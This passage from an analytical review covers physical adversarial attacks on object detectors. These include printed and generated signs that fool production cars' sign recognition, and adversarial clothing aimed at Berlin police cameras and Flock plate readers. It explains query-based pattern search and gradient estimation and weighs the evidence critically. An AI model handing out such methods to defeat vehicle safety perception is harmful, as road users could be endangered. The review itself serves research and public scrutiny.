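| C2, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted all six patterns, and both successes were against a car with a memory. This suggests that memory is not the main protection, since C1 would then have been the easiest car to fool. The scoring may explain part of this result. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so even a car that forgets signs immediately could defeat the attack with one brief detection. But that would only make C1 as hard to fool as C2, and two patterns that always fooled C2 never fooled C1.

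The two cars must therefore differ in some other way, most likely in their detectors. The evidence that C2 is more vulnerable in general is weaker. If the two successes had fallen at random among the 12 stop-sign combinations, both would have been against C2 about 23 percent of the time. C2's speed-limit function also resisted every pattern, although it has the same kind of memory.

Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's manufacturer may have adjusted its detector to avoid false alarms, or adjusted its accuracy separately for each type of sign. A detector that reports a stop sign only when it is very confident gives fewer false alarms, but a hiding attack doesn't have to lower its confidence as much. This explanation fits the results, though nobody outside the company can check it.

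Their comparison of the calculated and measured rates also covers different sets of signs. The calculated transfer rate for hiding attacks, 12.6 percent on average, is for stop signs only, while the fairly close 6.67 percent measured on the cars also includes speed limit signs. The cars' rate was 2 of 12, or 16.7 percent, for stop signs and 0 of 18 for speed limit signs. With so few successes, the stop-sign figures are consistent with the memory explanation and with many others.

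The low speed may also have contributed. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph and four at 30 mph. An attack with an independent 95 percent probability of blocking each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach 32 percent of the time at 5 mph and 81 percent at 30 mph. The rooftop test may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, higher speeds also helped a hiding attack.

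### False signs made with an image generator

The system-level analysis predicts that appearing attacks will work much better on commercial cars than hiding attacks, but the rooftop test did not include any appearing attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested one on two production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (November 2025).

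Their method, DiffSign, uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The aim is a picture that a car reads as a particular sign but that looks to people like a logo or graffiti. The method combines several parts:

- The written description leaves out features by which people would recognise the sign, such as the word "STOP".
- YOLOv5 looks for the target sign in the generated picture, and the optimisation changes the picture to make this detection more confident. It counts only boxes that fit the main object, so the effect does not end up in the background or in one corner of the pattern.
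- CLIP, a model that measures how well pictures match text, helps keep the picture close to the description, so that the sign's wording does not return.
- The attacker can set a style with a reference picture or further text. This matters for signs that the image generator does not know well, such as Chinese speed limits.

The method exploits the fact that people recognise a stop sign mostly by its lettering, while the detector relies more on its shape and colour. In a test with 100 people, only 19 percent recognised the stop sign in pictures made from a description that left out the text, while YOLOv5 still detected it in 82 percent of cases. Leaving out the shape instead lowered YOLOv5's detection rate to 62 percent.

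Ma and colleagues first filmed 60-centimetre posters outdoors and ran academic detectors on the videos. The false stop sign worked in 85.4 percent of frames in sunshine but only 47.8 percent at night. It also transferred to six detectors not used to make it, which reported a stop sign in 64 to 100 percent of frames in sunshine.

They drove each car past the poster ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either in front of the car or to one side. The target was a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and on one car they also tested a sign warning of children crossing. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they cleared the car's memory by driving away from the site, as Wang and colleagues had recommended.

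The false signs appeared on the display in 97 percent of runs, which would fit 29 successes in 30. If that was the count, the true rate is probably above 85 percent. The paper does not identify the cars or break the figure down by car, sign or position.

This is much stronger evidence than three runs per combination, and it agrees with the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. But it does not isolate the effect of memory, because the cars, signs and method all differed from those in the rooftop test, and DiffSign's pictures also did much better than earlier appearing attacks on single frames. In a digital comparison, SIB's false stop sign worked 98.6 percent of the time on the detector it was made for but averaged only 17.0 percent across eight detectors, while DiffSign averaged 82.7 percent.

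The test also lacks an unoptimised control poster of similar shape and colours. In digital tests, removing the detection term from the optimisation lowered the success rate to below 1 percent, so YOLOv5 was not fooled by just any generated picture. The cars might be fooled by a wider range of pictures than YOLOv5 was.

One detection may be enough to put a sign on a car's dashboard display, but it has to come early enough to make the car brake. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in simulation. DiffSign's false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, but SIB's never did, because the detector recognised it only from nearby, too late to affect the car's decision.

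Putting up a counterfeit sign would be simpler, but other drivers would notice it. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary sign. DiffSign pictures were still somewhat conspicuous, as only 41 percent thought one was likely to appear in daily life.

DiffSign was also difficult to filter out. It still succeeded 83 percent of the time against the patch filter NAPGuard. NutNet reduced the success rate to 44 percent, but the detector then recognised only 4 percent of genuine signs.

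### Patches that light up in the headlights

In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) also tested production systems in November 2025, including the one in a 2024 Toyota Yaris. Their patches use retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, as the surface of a road sign does. The patches are hard to notice by day but light up at night in the headlights of an approaching car, so the attacker does not need a projector or laser at the roadside.

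The researchers simulated the reflection and optimised the patches without using the detector's gradients. In driving tests, the attack succeeded at least 93.4 percent of the time from 35 metres away on the research models and 60 percent on a commercial system. This drop is much smaller than the one in the rooftop test. In a survey, people found the altered signs almost as inconspicuous as ordinary ones.

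### Recent attacks tested only on academic detectors

Most recent papers on driving film a printed pattern and then run a publicly available detector on the video, so a physical test on a road is not necessarily a test of a commercial product. One example is *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026), which presents AdvAD.

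AdvAD computes one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and adjusts each detector's weight during training. It reduces a detector's weight when the attack is doing badly against it, so that this detector does not dominate the optimisation. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt attack instead concentrated on the detector that was harder to fool. Adjusting the weights made little difference in AdvAD, since removing this step raised the detectors' mAP by less than half a point.

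The third detector in the tests, SSD, was the only one that AdvAD had not used in training. On COCO photos, its mAP was 56.89 with a plain grey patch, 37.47 with AdvPatch (an older patch computed on YOLOv5 alone) and 32.08 with AdvAD. Most of the loss therefore comes from the computed pattern, and training on two detectors lowers mAP by about five more points, a moderate improvement in transfer to one fairly old detector.

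Zhu and colleagues trained the patch on pedestrian photos. They placed it on trucks in the CARLA simulator, then printed it and filmed it with vehicles and people. They describe the physical success rates as high but support this only with example pictures. They did not test the patch on a car's own recognition system, so the study does not show whether it would affect one.

The table lists which of the recent studies tested a commercial system.

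| Study | Attack | Commercial system tested | Result on that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Printed signs, hiding | Four car models | 6.67% of runs |
| Ma and colleagues | Generated posters, appearing | Two cars | 97% of runs |
| Tsuruoka and colleagues | Retroreflective patches on signs | Two production systems | 60% on one system |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* | Printed patch, hiding a pedestrian | None | – |
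| Zimmer and colleagues | Near-infrared light on signs | None | – |
| *The Outline of Deception* | Patches along the edges of signs | None | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Printed patches on vehicles and people | None | – |

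## The Digital Camouflage shirt and police cameras in Berlin

As with commercial cars, outsiders rarely know which detector surveillance cameras run. The German artist Simon Weckert nevertheless designed a shirt, Digital Camouflage, in response to the cameras that the Berlin police installed in 2026 at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in the Kreuzberg district. The shirt has blurred, flower-like shapes in green and pink. It costs 90 to 120 dollars, according to a reader's comment under Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance*.

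Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes trying the shirt for the news site 404 Media. Weckert had installed YOLO on his own camera and connected it to a large screen, which showed Koebler in a green box labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared both times Koebler held the shirt in front of the body, and returned in between when Koebler pulled it away.

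This sequence makes it likely that the shirt removed the box, but it leaves a lot unmeasured:

- Koebler gives no distances or viewing angles, and describes holding the shirt, not walking around in it.
- The article describes two successes in two attempts. Even if these were independent trials, they would show only that the true success rate is probably above 22 percent.
- There was no control shirt. Any cloth held in front of the body hides part of it, and even the plain grey patch of Wu, Lim and colleagues made people harder to detect.
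- The demonstration used one detector. The article specifies neither the YOLO version nor the confidence threshold, and reports no test on another model.

Weckert told Koebler he can claim only that the shirt works against the well-known YOLO algorithm, not against the police cameras, because he does not know what technology they use. He plans to release a new pattern for every new YOLO version, much as fashion brands release seasonal collections. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* goes further than Weckert and describes the shirt as undetectable by AI video systems.

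Weckert told Dezeen that the saturated colours produce strong responses in the network's early layers, while the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. He says neither would be enough alone, but gives no results for either one separately. If he is right about the early layers, the pattern produces the kind of strong response that the patch filter Themis uses to find patches.

### Trying changes and computing gradients

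Weckert says he starts with a random pattern and checks YOLO's confidence score for "person". He then rotates or flips parts of the pattern, or changes their colours, and checks again. He calls this gradient ascent, but his description fits a query-based search better.

Let S(δ) be the person score that the detector gives when the pattern is δ. A gradient attack uses the detector's weights to work out how to change every value in the pattern at once. Lowering the score in this way is gradient descent, and it becomes gradient ascent if the attacker instead maximises a loss that rises as the score falls. A query-based search needs only the detector's output:

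1. Make a random change r to the pattern.
2. Run the detector on the changed pattern.
3. Keep the change if S(δ + r) is lower than S(δ), and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the score starts at 0.90. Rotating one shape lowers it to 0.84, so the search keeps the change. A new colour raises it to 0.88, so the search restores the old colour. Flipping another shape then lowers the score to 0.61. The search never calculates which change would help most.

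An attacker can also estimate a gradient from queries, by making each value slightly larger and then slightly smaller:

∂S/∂δᵢ ≈ [ S(δ + h·eᵢ) − S(δ − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ changes only value i. A pattern of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, so one complete estimate takes 540,000 queries, or 90 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. Describing the pattern with 100 numbers, such as the positions and colours of a few shapes, reduces this to 200 queries and 2 seconds. Computing the true gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of values.

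YOLO's weights are public, so Weckert could have calculated true gradients, and he may have done so for part of the work. The method makes little difference to whether the shirt works in Berlin, because both methods fit the pattern to the detector the designer uses. A query-based search could adapt the pattern to an unknown detector, but only if the designer could see that detector's scores.

### What the Berlin cameras detect

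Koebler describes the police cameras as object recognition cameras, but the official documents call the method behaviour pattern recognition. Berlin's interior ministry, the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, explains in *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026) that a change to the police law in December 2025 allowed this kind of automatic analysis at places with high crime rates. The same law rules out automated biometric remote identification, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (2026), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 1 June.

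The system has 30 cameras at 15 locations. According to Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Kameras am Kottbusser Tor*, its developers trained it to recognise blows, kicks and people lying on the ground. When it detects one of these, an alarm sounds in the police station and a dark monitor switches on. An officer then decides whether to send anyone. Testing began on 7 October and a four-week live trial in early November, so the system was not yet in regular operation when Koebler's article appeared on 1 September. (The transport operator BVG has separate detection cameras in tunnels and on tracks, including at Kottbusser Tor, as The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras* reports.)

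At the June hearing, the police named the German company adesso as their contractor. *Verhaltensscanner Berlin* reports that the video analysis software comes from Staige, a company in which adesso holds shares. The software's detection model does not appear to be public.

*Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum* (Meier, 2026) gives the most specific account of how the software works. The software draws a stick figure over each person, turns the figure's movements into numbers and compares them with training data. It raises the alarm if a crime seems likely enough or someone is lying on the ground. A common type of stick figure has 17 points, such as shoulders, elbows and knees. With two coordinates per point, one second of video at 30 frames per second gives 1,020 numbers per person.

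At the June hearing, Markus Müller gave a more detailed description of the software used in Mannheim and Hamburg, where he leads the projects. That software was developed by the Fraunhofer research organisation and is different from Berlin's. The example clips on Staige's website show no stick figures, according to *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt*.

The police also say that the software does not register clothing, which presumably means that it does not record what people wear or use it to judge their behaviour. A printed pattern could still have an effect, because the software has to find the stick figure in the same pixels that show the clothes.

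### How well the shirt might work in Berlin

The shirt's effect would depend partly on how the software finds people. Some systems first draw a box around each person and then look for joints inside it. If the shirt stopped them from drawing the box, they would have no figure to analyse. Other systems look for joints across the whole picture and then group them into people. A shirt covers the shoulders and hips but leaves the head, hands and legs visible, so these systems might still produce most of the figure.

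Even if the software begins with a YOLO detector, that detector may be a different version from Weckert's or have been trained on different data. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) measured how camouflage patterns transfer between YOLO architectures in digital pictures. Average precision fell by a mean of about 0.37 compared with reference patterns. A detector that scored 0.9 would fall to between 0.5 and 0.6, a considerable loss, but it would still detect many people.

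Individual results vary widely around this average. Zhou and colleagues' outfit for YOLOv3 also worked well against YOLOv8, while Hoory and colleagues' screen patterns for YOLOv2 rarely worked against YOLOv3. A pattern that works against one version of YOLO therefore may or may not work against another. Unlike Weckert's shirt, Zhou and colleagues' outfit also covered the legs and head, and Weckert's published account gives no indication that the shirt's pattern was trained on walking sequences like theirs.

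Camera height is another difficulty. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, point out that most adversarial clothing is designed for cameras near eye level, while surveillance cameras usually look down from above. This distorts the pattern and hides part of it, so a pattern developed for a frontal view may lose much of its effect. They trained their own pattern on simulated clothes seen from above and rewarded long runs of missed detections. In physical tests, it had a success rate of 74.8 percent against a YOLO detector and reduced average confidence from 84.30 to 39.38 percent.

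The shirt's size in pixels is also uncertain. *Jetzt beginnt die automatisierte Überwachung* reports that the police use two types of 8K camera, one of which combines several lenses into a 180-degree panorama. If that panorama is 7,680 pixels wide, a shirt half a metre wide spans about 61 pixels at 20 metres. Shrinking the whole panorama to a width of 640 pixels would reduce the shirt to 5 pixels, but a person would then be about 17 pixels tall and hard to detect in any clothes. The software therefore probably works on sections of the picture or at a higher resolution.

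More than one camera may also film the same person. If a shirt has a 60 percent chance of hiding its wearer from each of three cameras at a given moment, and the results are independent, it hides the wearer from all three only 22 percent of the time. In practice the results would be partly correlated because the cameras run the same software, but their different angles would still help the police.

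The shirt might lower the software's confidence in some frames, especially if the system uses a YOLO version close to Weckert's. It is much less likely to hide someone for their entire walk across the square. A more precise estimate would require knowing the model or testing the shirt on the system.

### Bill Swearingen's patterns and the Flock camera

The American security researcher Bill Swearingen has a similar project called noRecognition, which makes patterns for both clothing and cars. According to *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026), Swearingen spent a year running 31 million tests with a reinforcement learning model. Such a model tries something, receives a reward based on the result, and gradually becomes more likely to make successful choices. Swearingen's model generates patterns meant to stop detectors from recognising people and objects. This is more systematic than making random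 changes and keeping or undoing them, but like that method, it can work from a detector's output alone.

Thirty-one million tests in a year is about one per second, so almost all of them must have been digital. The highest score from so many tests may also overstate how well that pattern works, because it may partly reflect the particular pictures and detectors used. A fair measurement would test the pattern on new ones.

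The public test was much smaller. With the car channel Donut Media, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read number plates for American police forces. Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective. TechSpot's August report on the test gives no distances, number of runs or comparison with an unwrapped Yaris. Donut Media was still planning to release its video at the time.

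The Flock test went further than Weckert's demonstration by using a commercial surveillance camera instead of the designer's own set-up. But it involved a car, so it provides no direct evidence that the clothes work. The clothes are a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, made in runs of 50. Fast Company Middle East reports that each item gets its own pattern, so even a good test of one T-shirt would leave the others untested.

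Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. The concern is reasonable, since retraining the detector was enough to defeat the patches of Wei and colleagues, but secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the patterns. Weckert's shirt, by contrast, is on sale, so anyone can buy it, photograph it and use the pictures for training.

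### Detecting a person, recognising a face and reading a plate

Reports on such clothing often treat all camera software as one technology, but these are three different tasks:

| Task | What the software does | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | Finds people and draws a box around each | The whole body |
| Face recognition | Finds a face, turns it into a list of numbers and compares it with stored faces | The face |
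| Plate reading | Finds a shape that looks like a number plate and reads the characters | The plate |

A shirt that defeats person detection leaves the face uncovered, and face recognition software can find faces without first detecting the body. The Berlin system does not identify people by their faces, but it stores the video for about a month. Meier reports that footage needed as evidence may go through the Federal Criminal Police Office's face recognition system.

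The stick figures may not be anonymous either. At the June hearing, Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, said the figures preserve a person's gait, which software can use to identify the person.

The officers see ordinary video. Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, had said they would see only stick figures, but taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Kreuzberg* reports that she had to correct this in October. After an alarm, the monitor shows faces and clothing clearly, so if someone else nearby sets off the alarm, a person in a bright green and pink shirt will be easy to spot.

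Fooling plate readers takes a different kind of pattern. *This Shirt Hates Surveillance* describes clothes by the designer Kate Rose that show pictures of number plates, which plate readers record as false entries. This is an appearing attack, and it does not hide the wearer from a person detector.

Flock's cameras combine two of these tasks, detecting vehicles and reading their plates. If the software looks for plates only inside the boxes of detected vehicles, a wrap that hides the car also keeps the software from reading the plate. If it searches the whole picture, it may still read the plate. A test of the wrapped Yaris would therefore have to report separately whether the system detected a vehicle and whether it read the plate.

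### Tests on deployed systems

None of these studies and news reports includes a controlled test of adversarial clothing on a deployed surveillance system. The sources were not gathered by searching specifically for such tests, so one may exist. *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) calls such clothing probably "mostly security theater" and says there is no reason to trust it without serious testing.

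Testing the shirt at Kottbusser Tor would be harder than watching for a detection box on a screen. The system raises no alarm for someone who only walks past, whatever they are wearing, so the absence of an alarm would not show that the shirt had worked. Actors would have to stage the same scenes many times, in the patterned shirt and in an ordinary one, and the police would have to share the results.

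Testers need to compare Weckert's shirt with an ordinary one because behaviour recognition also fails without an attack. In a trial in Hamburg, the Fraunhofer software produced about 1,400 alerts, of which 11 were relevant to the police, and it missed a brawl. If Berlin's software missed a staged fight in which someone wore Weckert's shirt, testers could not tell from that run alone whether the shirt was the reason.
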